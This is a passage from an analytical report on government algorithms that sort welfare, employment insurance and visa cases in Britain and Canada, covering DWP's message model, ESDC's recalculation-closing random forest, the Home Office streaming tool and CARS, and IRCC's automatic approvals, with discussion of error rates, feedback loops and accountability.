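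DWP says that all messages will get a reply, but the ministers Quince (2019) and Rutley (2022) told Parliament, in written answers both titled *Universal Credit*, that not every journal entry requires a response. They added that staff monitor entries daily and receive a notification as soon as a claimant writes. Staff can reasonably leave a note about a job application unanswered, but someone still has to read it closely enough to see that nothing else in it needs an answer.

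MPs put those questions to find out how long replies take, and neither minister gave a figure. Sharma (2018), in *Universal Credit*, had already replied that DWP did not plan to publish one. Reply times are also not among DWP's main measures of service, which the National Audit Office's *DWP customer service* (2024) lists as customer satisfaction, the accuracy and timeliness of payments, and telephone performance. When an MP asked for jobcentres' average response time in April 2026, Timms (2026), in *Jobcentres*, referred to the annual report. There is no public figure for journal reply times, although Westminster Brief's *Departmental response times* quotes a minister as telling MPs that the average answering time on DWP's phone lines had improved by one minute and 12 seconds.

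Indirect evidence suggests DWP's ordinary processes are under strain. In April 2026 Western acknowledged recent delays in answering correspondence, partly because people were moving to Universal Credit from older benefits, and said DWP was recruiting and training more staff. The National Audit Office's *Work coach shortage leads DWP to reduce support for Universal Credit claimants* found that DWP had on average 2,100 fewer work coaches than it needed in the first half of 2024–25, and that 57% of jobcentres had cut support for claimants at times when caseloads were too high.

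Disability News Service's *Union report exposes how staffing crisis at DWP is harming ‘vulnerable’ claimants* (2026) describes the newest evidence, a union survey in which 76.6% of 4,744 DWP workers said there were too few staff. One wrote that vulnerable claimants "often get missed". The respondents were union members who chose to reply, and the published comments do not mention journal messages, so the survey cannot show how many messages go unanswered. DWP responded that it keeps workloads and staffing under review.

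### Unanswered messages in serious cases

DWP's *Advanced Customer Support* covers 47 internal reviews of deaths and serious harm completed in 2022–23, including cases in which staff failed to act on messages. One claimant wrote in the journal asking for support and got no reply. Another wrote that their mental health had got worse, and staff were slow to request a safeguarding visit. A third wrote at a weekend and heard nothing until the next working day. A model that flagged urgent messages would not have shortened that delay unless someone was at work to see the flag.

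The 2023–24 edition of DWP's *Advanced Customer Support* covers 87 reviews. One claimant sent a message saying they were suicidal, and staff did not take appropriate action. Another threatened self-harm in writing. Staff did not follow the procedure for such threats, and DWP decided to cut the claimant's benefit as a penalty (a sanction) without considering their mental health.

None of these reviews mentions the model. DWP does not date the events or say when it introduced the tool, so it is unclear whether the model was running at the time. After the late safeguarding visit, DWP reported that the journal now highlights worrying messages, which may refer to the model or to the earlier manual flags. The cases do show that the ordinary process, which DWP relies on for messages the model misses, has failed people in serious trouble. They do not show how often, because DWP reviews only a small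 number of very serious cases.

Some pleas for help may never reach the model. Claimants also type text into "to-dos", tasks they complete in their accounts, and one of the 2023–24 reviews led DWP to consider whether software could detect mentions of suicide there. The published outcome of that review does not mention such software. The model also cannot help someone who is unable to send a message. Child Poverty Action Group's *You reap what you code* (2023) reported that DWP froze the journal when it refused or ended a claim, which stopped claimants from posting new messages when some of them would have had no income.

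Other messages matter because of who sends them. In *Nazerine Anderson*, a coroner's report to DWP, Butler (2024) criticised the department for failing to act on requests to communicate with Anderson through her daughter because of the risks to her mental health. Anderson had repeated the request in phone calls and journal entries. She died in June 2023, according to Disability News Service. The coroner did not link her death to the model. A request to speak to someone's daughter need not contain alarming words. A case manager who knew Anderson's history could have recognised its importance, but a model that uses only the text of each message could not.

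Even a correct flag helps only if someone acts on it. *Tamara Logan* (Mutch, 2026), another coroner's report, concerns a woman claiming a disability benefit whose DWP file carried a warning about self-harm and suicidal thoughts. DWP wrongly cut her award in 2025 and told her in a standard letter. The coroner found that the decision and how DWP communicated it had contributed significantly to her death.

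## Canada's model for closing employment insurance recalculations

Employment and Social Development Canada (ESDC), which runs Canada's employment insurance, has a model that predicts which recalculations of old claims would change nothing, so that the department can close them without doing them. This is more final than DWP's sorting, where a message the model misses stays in a queue and a case manager may still read it.

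Employment insurance mainly pays people who have lost their jobs. Their employers report hours, earnings and dates of work on a form called a record of employment. According to the Government of Canada's *Chapter 4*, the part of its 2024–25 monitoring report that covers the programme's administration, staff use these records to work out whether someone qualifies, how much they get each week and for how many weeks. Employers issue nearly 12 million records a year, and some are late or wrong. New information about a claim that staff have already processed can create a work item for an officer to recalculate the benefit. The benefit usually stays the same, but ESDC pays the difference if the claimant got too little and recovers the excess if they got too much.

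ESDC has had about 300,000 of these work items a year since 2013, according to *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, its 2024 questionnaire about the model. ESDC says that electronic records greatly increased the number, presumably because they go straight into a claimant's file and can trigger a recalculation even when they make no difference. During the pandemic the number rose to over 1.7 million. ESDC attributes this to measures that simplified claims, but does not say whether 1.7 million was one year's new work or the total backlog. Meanwhile, ESDC had assigned fewer officers to review old claims so that it could pay new claimants on time.

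### How the model sorts a claim

The model is a random forest, which combines many decision trees. A decision tree is a series of questions about a case, where each answer determines the next question. A program builds hundreds of trees, each from a random sample of past cases, choosing each question from a random selection of facts. The trees differ, so their mistakes partly cancel out when the program counts how many trees make each prediction.

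ESDC's model predicts whether the benefit rate will increase, decrease or stay the same. The department has not published the questions in its decision trees, but one tree might check whether the new record covers the weeks that determined the rate, and then how far its earnings differ from the old record's. Suppose that 430 of 500 trees predict no change, 50 an increase and 20 a decrease. If the department uses the most common prediction, it closes the item, even though one tree in ten indicated an underpayment. A more cautious rule would close an item only when at least 95% of the trees give the same result, and would leave more work for officers. ESDC does not say which rule it uses.

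Past recalculations should make good training data because each produced a definite amount, whereas DWP's message model was trained on flags that depended on keywords. But once ESDC starts closing items without recalculating them, it will learn the right answer only for those an officer checks.

### A claimant who is owed $300

Suppose a roofer loses his job in November 2022, and his employer leaves some overtime off his record. He collects benefits for 30 weeks, until June 2023, and then finds work. In August the employer files a corrected record. With the overtime included, his benefit should have been $10 a week higher, so ESDC owes him $300. Before an officer gets to the work item, the model labels it "no change" and ESDC closes it.

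The assessment does not provide for a letter to the roofer. An officer will recalculate his claim if he asks about his file, but he has no obvious reason to ask. He could find the corrected record in his online account, but he would have to think to look there after his benefits had ended and work out what his rate should have been.

According to ESDC, the worst case is that the model classifies a claim as "no change" when the claimant is entitled to a higher rate. ESDC's 2023 *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* put the median loss in such cases at $300 and the average at $900. An average so far above the median means that some people lose much more than $900. The 2024 assessment repeats the worst case but leaves out the amounts.

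Section 52 of the Government of Canada's *Employment Insurance Act* (2013) applies when the Canada Employment Insurance Commission, the body legally responsible for the programme, decides to reconsider a claim like the roofer's. If the Commission finds an underpayment, it must calculate the amount, notify the claimant and pay. The official guide for staff, the Government of Canada's *Digest of Benefit Entitlement Principles Chapter 17*, says the Commission "always reconsiders" a claim when benefits may be payable as a result. But these duties help only if someone notices a possible underpayment, and the "no change" label makes that less likely.

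The Commission also has a time limit, normally 36 months from each week of benefits. It can reconsider a claim only if, within that time, it can decide to do so, make the new decision, calculate the amount and notify the claimant. The time limit for the roofer's first $10 therefore ends in November 2025, and for his last in June 2026. The limit is 72 months if someone made a false or misleading statement, which probably helps the government recover overpayments more often than it helps claimants. According to the guide, the Commission can still correct the family supplement, an addition for low-income parents, in a claimant's favour after 36 months.

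For the oldest claims, the limit had often expired before ESDC used the model on them. ESDC started with claims from before March 2020 and completed over 40,000 of them in July 2023, according to its *Reducing Employment Insurance Backlog* (2023). If section 52 governed these recalculations, as the guide suggests, the Commission could by then no longer correct underpayments for weeks before July 2020 unless a false statement or some other exception applied. An officer opening such an item would also have been too late, because of the backlog. For newer claims, closing an item by mistake can let the limit expire on money that ESDC could still have paid.

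### What "a rate of 90%" could mean

ESDC says the model correctly identifies claims that need no change "at a rate of 90%". This could mean precision or recall, and the difference matters a great deal to people like the roofer.

If the 90% figure is precision, 90% of the items labelled "no change" needed no change, and the department would have wrongly closed 10,000 of every 100,000. That would be a poor result. In 2023 ESDC estimated that a recalculation had around a 10% chance of changing anything, so closing 100,000 items at random would also produce about 10,000 errors.

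If it is recall, the model finds 90% of the claims that need no change and leaves the other 10% for officers. That is useful for planning staff time, but it does not reveal how many claims the model closes by mistake. For that, one also needs m, the share of claims needing a change that the model labels "no change". If 10% of all recalculations change something, then:

wrong share of closed items = 0.1m ÷ (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1m)

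| Share of claims needing a change that the model labels "no change" (m) | Wrong closures per 100,000 closed items |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 1,200 |
| 50% | about 5,800 |
| 90% | 10,000 |

Recall seems the more likely meaning, since it fits the wording and would make the model useful. But in 2023 the department wrote that the model identified these claims "with an accuracy of 90%", which might mean overall accuracy, and a program could reach that figure by labelling every claim "no change".

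Neither precision nor recall gives the number of people underpaid, and recall does not give even the total number of wrong closures. The 10,000 wrong closures in the precision example would include both people who were underpaid and people who were overpaid and keep the excess. ESDC has not published the split. At the 2023 average of $900 each, the underpaid would lose about $2.7 million in total if they made up 30% of the errors (3,000 people), or about $6.3 million if they made up 70% (7,000 people).

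Officers also make mistakes. The Government of Canada reports that in 2024–25 the department's quality reviewers checked 43,641 files processed by staff and found no confirmed or potential error affecting the claimant in 81% of them. The reviewers looked at many kinds of work and counted suspected errors, so this figure is a poor guide to how often officers get recalculations wrong. Still, a model with 1,200 wrong closures per 100,000 might well be more accurate than the officers who would otherwise do the work, and ESDC could test this by having officers recalculate a sample of the same claims twice.

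### How 30 points became Level 1

Canadian departments must complete an impact assessment for systems that make or support administrative decisions. The project team answers a questionnaire that assigns points for risk. The total, as a share of the maximum, puts the system in one of four levels, which determine the required safeguards. As of 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* set the maximum at 126 points and assigned scores of up to 25% to Level 1. ESDC's model scored 30 points, or 23.8%.

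Questions about data accounted for 18 of the 30 points, including four for using personal information. The team answered that clients were not particularly vulnerable and that the stakes were not very high, and those answers added no points. It also rated the effects as reversible and brief, with little to no impact on people's rights, equality, health or finances, or on the environment. Each of those seven answers added one point.

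Some of this is reasonable, since a one-off loss of $300 on an old claim is small beside the loss of a whole benefit. But the people concerned had recently been out of work, some would lose far more than $300, and the time limit makes the loss permanent. The team addressed none of these points in its reasons. Asked why the effects would be brief and reversible, it wrote a paragraph about reducing the backlog and letting officers concentrate on important cases. It used the same paragraph to explain why it expected little impact on rights, and again for equality and dignity.

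The 2023 assessment had put the model in Level 2, with a lower score.

| Question | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Is there intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation? | Yes: 3 | No: 0 |
| What is the system's role? | Replaces a human decision: 3 | Supports an officer: 2 |
| Does it interface with other IT systems? | No: 0 | Yes: 4 |
| What would happen without it? | Not asked | Service would suffer: 2 |
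| How would it affect equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy? | Not asked | Little to no impact: 1 |
| All other questions | 21 | 21 |
| **Total** | **27** | **30** |
| **Level** | **2** | **1** |

The level fell although the score rose, because the Treasury Board had changed the questionnaire in the meantime. Under the old version, 27 points was enough for Level 2, so the maximum was at most about 108. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) explains that officials adjusted the scoring as they added questions.

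The change from "yes" to "no" on public scrutiny also affected the result. If a "yes" was still worth three points in 2024, keeping the old answer would have brought the total to 33, or 26.2%, and kept the model in Level 2. ESDC does not explain why it changed the answer, or why a system that replaced a human decision in 2023 only supported an officer a year later, when its purpose in both years was to close items labelled "no change".

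At Level 2, the department would have needed a peer review and a plain-language notice wherever it offers the service, such as on its website and by phone. Level 1 requires neither. The notice would not have told the roofer that ESDC had closed his item, but it might have prompted him to ask. Neither level requires a human to take part in each decision. Level 1 still requires a published general explanation of how the system works and, where appropriate, how people can challenge the result.

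The Treasury Board also tells teams that don't know the answer to a question on the questionnaire to choose the one with the lowest score. A team that has never measured how many people its model underpays can therefore score as well as one that has measured it and found almost none. Benoit Deshaies, a Treasury Board official who oversees the process, told Kaye that assessments had improved but varied in quality, and that departments did not have to work with his team. ESDC's 2024 assessment contains at least one apparent contradiction that a careful reader could have caught. ESDC reported that the system interfaces with other IT systems, but also that the information stays in a closed system with no connection to any other.

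### Safeguards and results

ESDC officers check a random selection of the claims for which the model predicts no change. Checking enough claims could reveal the error rate and the share of errors that leave people underpaid, but the department has not published the number of checks or the results. An audit trail records every recommendation and the version of the model that made it, so ESDC could trace the affected claims if it later discovered a fault. Staff can override the model, and the department says that clients have a recourse process.

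Some of these measures would do little for the roofer. The recourse process, for example, is for clients who wish to challenge a decision, and he doesn't know that one was made. In the assessment, ESDC also says that the audit trail cannot help generate a notification, that the system cannot give reasons for its recommendations, and that users have no way to give feedback. ESDC consulted no external stakeholders and did not analyse how the data might affect different groups of people.

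The 2024 assessment leaves some doubt about whether the model was already running. The English version describes a model "being trained" and the steps to take before deploying it. The French version, ESDC's *Résultats de l'évaluation de l'incidence algorithmique*, describes the deployment in the past tense, which fits the 40,000 claims completed in July 2023. That first project had been peer reviewed, and ESDC had called its model "one-shot". The successor covers ended and dormant claims more generally. ESDC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, the public summary that accompanies the assessment, says the department will keep using and testing the model "in the coming years", possibly with methods other than a random forest. ESDC's *How we use advanced analytics, automation and other technologies to improve services* also lists the model among the systems the department "currently employs".

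The backlog of claims awaiting review halved in the year to March 2024 and reached the department's target the following year. The model may have helped, but ESDC also increased the number of officers trained for complex reviews from 681 to 2,038, and it has not said how many items the model closed after the first batch. That batch of 40,000 claims was small compared with the 1.7 million work items of the pandemic.

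The department has apparently not updated the assessment either, as its record on the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* was last changed in November 2024. Under the newer rules in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, departments are to review and update published assessments on a schedule. The questionnaire now has 65 risk questions and a maximum of 169 points. Some of the new questions cover how well a system performs for different groups of clients, so a new assessment could be more informative.

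Even so, Canada publishes more about this model than most governments do about theirs. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) studied all 409 systems in the country's federal AI register and found that the entries systematically obscured staff discretion and how agencies manage uncertainty. The paper calls the result "visibility without contestability". The roofer could read all 20 pages of ESDC's assessment without learning that the model had sorted his claim.

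### A model that leaves doubtful cases to officers

ESDC takes a more cautious approach with another model, which reads employers' comments on records of employment. Employers can add a comment to explain something unusual, but many comments repeat information from elsewhere on the form. Before the department introduced the model in 2020, a comment on the latest record in a claim stopped automatic processing and created a work item for an officer.

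ESDC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* for the comments model sets four conditions for a comment to bypass the officer. The comment must concern the reason the person stopped working, be broadly consistent with the reason code on the form, and contain no extra information such as dates or dollar amounts. The model's confidence must also exceed a threshold specific to that reason. "Laid off, shortage of work" would probably bypass the officer if the code matched, while "Laid off, owed $600 in holiday pay" would go to an officer.

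When a comment passes, the model may adjust the reason code, and it moves the comment where it no longer creates a work item. The original text stays on file. In 2024–25, the model processed 51.3% of about 920,000 records with comments, and officers had 30.7% fewer work items as a result. The Government of Canada reports that the model is 99.6% accurate. If that figure applies to the records it processed, the model made about 1,900 mistakes that year.

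Some of those mistakes could affect eligibility, because someone who quits without good reason may not qualify for benefits. Disputes over quitting made up 22% of the requests for reconsideration that year, more than any other issue. But a claimant who loses benefits because of a wrong reason code receives a decision they can challenge. In 2024–25, ESDC reversed or changed 47.9% of the decisions that claimants asked it to reconsider.

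## Sorting visa applications in Britain and Canada

Everyone who applies for a visa should eventually get a decision, so an application is unlikely to vanish the way the Canadian roofer's $300 did. But software can still sort it wrongly without anyone noticing. A refused applicant can read the officer's reasons and dispute them, but she will probably never learn how the software rated her file or whether the rating affected the officer's view of it.

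Governments sort visa applications because they receive so many and some are much easier to decide than others. Britain processed about 2.9 million in the year to March 2016, more than three quarters of them for visits, according to the immigration inspectorate's *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (2017). An officer has to judge whether each visitor will go home at the end of the trip, often from bank statements, employment details and past travel. It makes sense to deal quickly with a regular visitor who has always left on time and to spend longer on someone whose documents look odd.

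### Red, amber and green files

From 2015 to 2020 the Home Office, which runs Britain's immigration system, used a "streaming tool" that marked each application green for low risk, amber for medium or red for high. The early version used a series of yes/no questions. Staff in Croydon, one of the main decision centres, recalled that temporarily deleting one question had turned some normally green applications amber.

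The later version was a Microsoft Access database that added up scores. *An inspection of the Home Office’s Network Consolidation Programme* (Bolt, 2020) lists some of the factors, including nationality, age, occupation, travel history and reason for travel. The database also used a year's records of "immigration harm", such as breaches of visa conditions, linked to particular groups of applicants, so part of an applicant's score could depend on what other people had done.

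The Home Office also kept an unpublished list of nationalities it considered risky, and anyone with a listed nationality automatically got a red rating, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). British law normally forbids public bodies to discriminate by nationality, but a minister could authorise "more rigorous examination" of applications from certain countries, and the Home Office relied on such an authorisation.

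### What the colour changed

In Croydon, the colour determined how many visitor applications an officer was expected to decide in a day. The table shows these targets as minutes per application, assuming a working day of seven and a half hours, along with the results for January and February 2017.

| Stream | Daily target per officer | Minutes per file | Applications | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
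| Green | 75 | 6 | 13,560 | 3.6% |
| Amber | 35 | 13 | 3,662 | 18.9% |
| Red | 25 | 18 | 6,421 | 51.4% |

Officers refused red applications 14 times as often as green ones, but this doesn't show that the colour caused the refusals. The tool was supposed to pick out weak applications, and if it worked well, officers who never saw the colours would also have refused far more of the red ones. Nearly half of the red applicants got their visas, so red did not mean automatic refusal.

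Applications to settle in Britain offer a rough comparison. In the same two months, Croydon granted 72% of red settlement applications but 63% of amber ones. Officers deciding these had a target of 12 a day, whatever the colour. Perhaps the colour mattered less when it did not change how long an officer could spend on a file. However, the inspectors did not report how many settlement applications there were, and if there were few, the pattern could be due to chance.

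There is better evidence that some staff relied on the colours. When inspectors disputed decisions, managers appeared to use the rating to justify them. Thirteen visa grants in Croydon had nearly identical notes, which included the words "Streamed Green. Risk assessment – Low" and nothing about the applicant's circumstances. In 2019, staff at all four centres that Bolt's team visited worried about overreliance on the tool.

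The rules on checking decisions also encouraged officers to agree with the colour. By 2019 an officer needed a manager's approval to grant a red application, or to refuse a green one without further checks or adverse information. An officer who followed the colour usually needed no approval, which must have been tempting for someone with 25 files to finish.

Under the same rules, mistaken decisions that matched the colour rating received the least checking. Managers had to review decisions that went against the rating, and in early 2017 Croydon officers made more than 3,600 of these, over 700 for each of the five managers in post. Managers had to review the other decisions only through general quality checks, for which they had little time. If the tool wrongly marked a good application red and an officer then wrongly refused it, the result would have looked like a success for the tool.

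This also makes the tool's precision hard to measure. If every refusal was correct, the precision of a red rating was 51% in Croydon. For Indian applications in 2018 it was only 35%, and an internal review concluded that the criteria "could be tighter". But if officers had refused every application rated red, precision measured this way would have been 100%, however bad the tool was.

Bolt, then the chief inspector, was more worried about green files than red ones. He watched an officer grant two linked red applications once satisfied with the evidence, and was confident that staff did not refuse red files automatically. But staff told him they granted 99.5% of green applications from African visitors, and he found it "less clear" that officers assessed every green file on its merits. The Home Office had strongly rejected the inspectorate's earlier concern that the tool was becoming "a de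 facto decision-making tool", but a manager later told inspectors that under the old system "red was refuse and green was issue".

### How past refusals could lead to new ones

The Home Office could put a nationality on its list because of a high number of "adverse events", such as overstaying or working illegally. Refused visa applications also counted as adverse events, according to UK Human Rights Blog. Refusals could therefore put a nationality on the list, its applicants would then be marked red, and officers refused red applications more often.

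Suppose that people from two countries make equally good applications, and that officers who did not see the colour ratings would refuse 20% of each. A country goes on the list if its refusal rate passes 22%, and the extra suspicion then raises its rate to 28%. One year, by chance, officers refuse 23% of applicants from the first country and 20% from the second. The first country goes on the list, and its higher refusal rate keeps it there every year after that. An official who checked the list against the statistics would conclude that it was accurate. The numbers are invented, but any list with a cut-off can keep a country on it in this way if being on it raises refusals enough.

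A tool that adds points in proportion to past refusals has a different effect:

this year's refusal rate = u + k × last year's refusal rate

Here u is the part of the rate that does not depend on past refusals, and k is the strength of their influence. If k is below 1, the rate settles at u ÷ (1 − k). With k at 0.25, a country with a u of 12% settles at 16%, and one with a u of 24% settles at 32%. One unlucky year no longer has a permanent effect, because its influence shrinks by three quarters each year. But the gap between the two countries grows from 12 percentage points to 16 and stays there.

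The Home Office also gets one-sided feedback, like a mailroom that checks only flagged letters. Someone who is refused a visa cannot show that she would have gone home, but the Home Office still counts the refusal as an adverse event.

UK Human Rights Blog compares the tool to reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its own actions. Staff updated the tool with new data, so the loop could work without the tool learning anything itself. Nobody has published how much weight refusals had, so the number of people the loop affected is unknown.

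### The legal challenge and the replacement

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, and Foxglove, a legal campaign group, challenged the tool in court in 2020, arguing that it discriminated by race and that the feedback loop made its results irrational. The authorisation allowed extra scrutiny for some nationalities, but they argued that the colour ratings went beyond this and influenced decisions, because an officer who sees a red rating will give more weight to evidence against the applicant. Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), an account from the claimants' barristers, adds that applications from "suspect" nationalities took longer to decide. Foxglove also argued that the Home Office had not done a required data protection assessment.

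The government denied that the tool was discriminatory, but on 3 August 2020 its lawyers wrote that the government would stop using it. It did so four days later, according to Euronews' *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020). No court ruled on the claims. In their letter, the lawyers promised that officials would sort applications by personal attributes during a redesign and that "nationality will not be taken into account".

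The first replacement was a manual check. Neal (2023), in *An inspection of visit visa operations*, lists its four conditions:

- the applicant had travelled to Britain or Ireland, or lived in one of a group of European countries, in the past five years
- the trip would cost the applicant no more than 10% of their annual income
- the applicant, or whoever was paying, had worked for the past two years
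- the stay would last less than a month

An application that met at least three conditions was "non-complex" and went to a junior officer. All other applications were "complex" and went to a more senior officer.

Suppose a nurse who earns £9,000 a year wants to spend £1,100 on two weeks in Britain for her sister's wedding. She has a steady job but has never been to Europe, and the trip would cost 12% of her annual income. She meets two conditions, so her application is complex. A nurse in a richer country who earns £30,000 would meet three, even if she planned the same trip and had never been to Europe either. The person sorting the applications isn't shown either nurse's nationality, but a test based on income can still treat people from poor countries differently.

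The Home Office resumed using nationality to sort applications in October 2021, under a new ministerial authorisation. The next month it partly automated the process and named it the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS). At the end of 2022, CARS had 41 risk profiles, covering 21 nationalities, that sent matching applications to senior officers. Each profile combined nationality with other details, but some were still broad. The Home Office justified one of these by reporting that about 6% of matching applicants had claimed asylum after getting a visa, though the profile would presumably have sent the other 94% to a senior officer too.

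The Home Office's guidance, *Complexity application routing solution (visits)* (2023), describes a version with three steps:

1. The software looks for a match with a risk profile or with details, such as phone numbers, from earlier fraudulent applications. Any match makes the file complex.
2. It looks for a single strong sign that the application will be easy or hard, such as previous travel that complied with immigration law, or a criminal record.
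3. If it finds neither, it checks nine weaker signs in the applicant's favour. The file is non-complex only if at least three apply, including one that staff can verify from official records or other objective evidence.

Files the software cannot place go to senior officers too, so "complex" may just mean there was too little information. According to the guidance, CARS "is not automated decision making or machine learning", but staff must record the reason for a rating as "outcome of streaming tool".

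Junior officers can grant visas but not refuse them, and must pass doubtful applications to a senior officer. Neal found that these transfers did not count towards a junior officer's daily target of 40 to 50 applications, so an officer who was behind had a reason to grant a doubtful application.

The new system seems fairer than the old one. Inspectors checked 100 files and agreed with the sorting of 96, but they were checking whether staff and software had followed the rules, not whether the "complex" applications were really harder. In 81 files, they saw no evidence that the sorting had influenced the decision. In the other 19, the officer had written that they took the sorting into account, but staff said this note was standard wording.

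The sorting still affects how long people wait, even though everyone pays the same standard fee. The table shows what happened to 6,280 applications that the Home Office received on 1 November 2022.

| Route | Applications | Decided within 15 working days |
|---|---|---|
| Non-complex | 3,091 | 92% |
| Complex | 2,660 | 50% |
| First non-complex, then transferred as complex | 529 | 30% |

People whose files started in the fast group and moved to the slow one waited longest. About 15% of the files first marked non-complex ended up in the slow group.

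The Home Office also kept part of the old feedback loop. A country could join the new list if many of its nationals claimed asylum, or if officers often refused them under two rules on false information and deception. Those refusals are a narrower measure than all refusals, and a forged bank statement is better evidence than an officer's suspicion. In one week, staff in Croydon found 80 to 100 forgeries in files that CARS had sent for extra checks. These were probably worth finding, but applications from unlisted countries are less likely to get such checks, so forgeries in them are more likely to be missed and the list may exaggerate the difference between countries.

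Neal concluded that CARS was, on balance, consistent with equality law, but he found practices outside the official policy. One office required applications from first-time travellers from Africa to go to a senior caseworker, and inspectors could not establish a legal basis for this. The Home Office has since extended CARS to student visas (UK Visas and Immigration, *Complexity application routing solution*, 2023) and family visas (*Complexity application routing solution (family migration)*, 2025).

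### Choosing cases for enforcement

The Home Office also sorts people who are already in Britain. A tool named Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) recommends people for particular immigration decisions or for enforcement action. Wilson Solicitors, a law firm that supplied evidence about IPIC, says the tool's recommendations help determine whether the Home Office detains someone, removes them from the country or offers them a voluntary return. The firm adds that staff can filter cases by nationality, which could be used to select people in large numbers.

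Unlike the streaming tool, IPIC can affect people who have not asked the Home Office for anything. Someone it wrongly ranks high may face detention, while someone it ranks too low might wait longer for a decision that would have settled their status. The person waiting would have no way to tell whether the ranking or an ordinary backlog caused the delay.

Privacy International, a campaign group, spent a year making information requests and complained to the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, before the Home Office released details of how IPIC works. In a separate decision notice, the regulator ruled that the Home Office could keep parts of the IPIC documents secret to protect immigration controls. As with DWP's letter scanner, secrecy makes the tool harder to get round, but outsiders also have more difficulty telling whether it has a feedback problem like the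 streaming tool's.

In August 2025, Privacy International filed a complaint with the regulator about IPIC and a second tool, which the Home Office uses to review electronic monitoring. Its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* objects to large-scale processing of migrants' data, including special category data, the legal term for sensitive details such as health and ethnicity. The group's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* also objects that staff do not review the recommendations adequately and that migrants know too little about the tools to challenge them. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the Open Rights Group published in October, still describes IPIC as opaque.

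### Canada's automatic approvals

Canada uses software roughly as Britain uses junior officers, to approve easy cases and pass on the rest. The two main tests for a visitor visa are eligibility (meeting the requirements for a visit) and admissibility (having nothing, such as a serious criminal record, that bars the applicant). For some routine applications, a model approves eligibility automatically, then an officer checks admissibility and makes the final decision. The model sorts the remaining applications into groups, and officers assess them on both tests.

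Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) began using models to sort online visa applications from China and India in 2018. It updated those two models in January 2022 and added a third for all other countries, according to its briefing note for the minister, *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026). The country an application comes from therefore determines which model sorts it.

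Not all of the department's tools use machine learning. The table is based on the Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department*, which separates rules that officers wrote from those that also use "advanced analytics".

| What the tool does | Officers' rules only | Officers' rules and advanced analytics |
|---|---|---|
| Approves the whole application in some cases | Electronic travel authorisations; emergency travel from Ukraine | None |
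| Approves eligibility in routine cases | Work permit extensions; International Experience Canada permits | Visitor visas from overseas; visitor records, which let people stay longer; spouses and partners |
| Assigns files to officers | Study permits; visitor visas from within Canada; seasonal farm workers | Visitor visas from overseas; visitor records; spouses and partners overseas |

The department does not require an impact assessment for tools that only assign files, although it has published some for tools that are part of a larger automated system.

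When officers write the rules themselves, they decide in advance which facts make an application easy. They might approve anyone who has visited Canada twice in five years and left on time. With machine learning, the department first looks for patterns in past decisions. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* explains that managers approved the use of AI to generate "if-then" rules in 2017. A program might find that officers had approved 99% of applicants who were over 45, had a job and had visited the United States. The department could turn this into a fixed rule, which would then apply without further learning. (Both rules here are invented.)

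A fixed rule is easier to explain than a model that keeps changing, but it can preserve old mistakes. If officers used to refuse too many people from one region, few combinations of facts in applications from that region will have a 99% approval rate. Its applicants will get fewer automatic approvals, even if officers have since become fairer. This feedback loop is weaker than the British one because missing an automatic approval does not itself count against anyone. It could still grow if the department later retrained the model on decisions that included its own approvals, since those approvals would make the old rules look more reliable than they were.

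### Why approval-only automation can still do harm

IRCC says that only officers can refuse an application and that its tools cannot recommend a refusal. It describes the groups as a way to distribute files according to officers' capacity or the features of an application, such as a need for local knowledge. Officers are also taught that the lack of automatic approval is not a reason to refuse a file.

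These are real safeguards, and automatic approval may reduce the number of wrongful refusals. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 800 should get visas. If officers wrongly refuse 3% of good applications, they refuse 24 people who should get visas. Now suppose a model automatically approves the eligibility of 300 good applications, and all 300 applicants get visas. Officers receive the other 700 applications, of which 500 are good. At the same 3% error rate, they wrongly refuse 15 people.

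But the model had left all 15 out of the fast route. It hasn't refused anyone, but its sorting has determined who is exposed to the officers' mistakes. A good applicant with an unusual job or little travel history misses the fast route and faces the 3% risk, while a similar applicant who fits a rule avoids both. Neither the briefing note nor the strategy mentions telling applicants which route their files took. The strategy promises people clear information and ways to challenge outcomes, but applicants can't challenge their exclusion from the fast route if they don't know about it.

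The model also changes the mix of applications officers see. Removing the 300 easy ones raises the share of weak applications from one in five to two in seven, and officers who get used to finding more problems may start to see them in good files as well. If their error rate rises above 3%, the good applicants in the remaining pile are worse off than they were without the model. If it rises above 4.8%, the total number of wrongful refusals exceeds the original 24. The rate could also fall, because officers would have more time for each file unless the department used the savings to reduce staff.

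JCWI and Foxglove's argument about confirmation bias applies here too. IRCC's answer depends heavily on training, and British staff likewise told inspectors that a red or green rating was only a guide. Officers would not need this training if they could not tell which files had missed automatic approval. Although the department presents the groups as a matter of workload, it describes files on the fast route as "straightforward, low-risk" in its strategy, so an officer could easily conclude that the others are riskier.

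Canada's system differs from Britain's in important ways. Its visitor visa models have no published equivalent of the British red rating, which requires a manager's approval before an officer can grant a visa. Canada also keeps fraud detection partly separate. Since 2023, IRCC has used the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool to find patterns in cases where officers confirmed that someone had tried to misuse the system, and it uses these patterns to select new files for further verification. IRCC says that officers who decide applications do not receive the tool's results directly, and that a two-step human review protects applicants from being refused merely because software flagged them. These safeguards should reduce bias, although an officer may still guess why a file has had extra checks.

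Refusal rates for each group would help show who is right, but the briefing note and the strategy do not include them. On their own, these rates would have the same weakness as the British figures, because officers should refuse more of the harder cases. A better test would compare applications that only just qualified for automatic approval with similar ones that only just missed it. The department could also send officers a random sample of files that would have qualified, without telling them which files these were, and count how many they refused.

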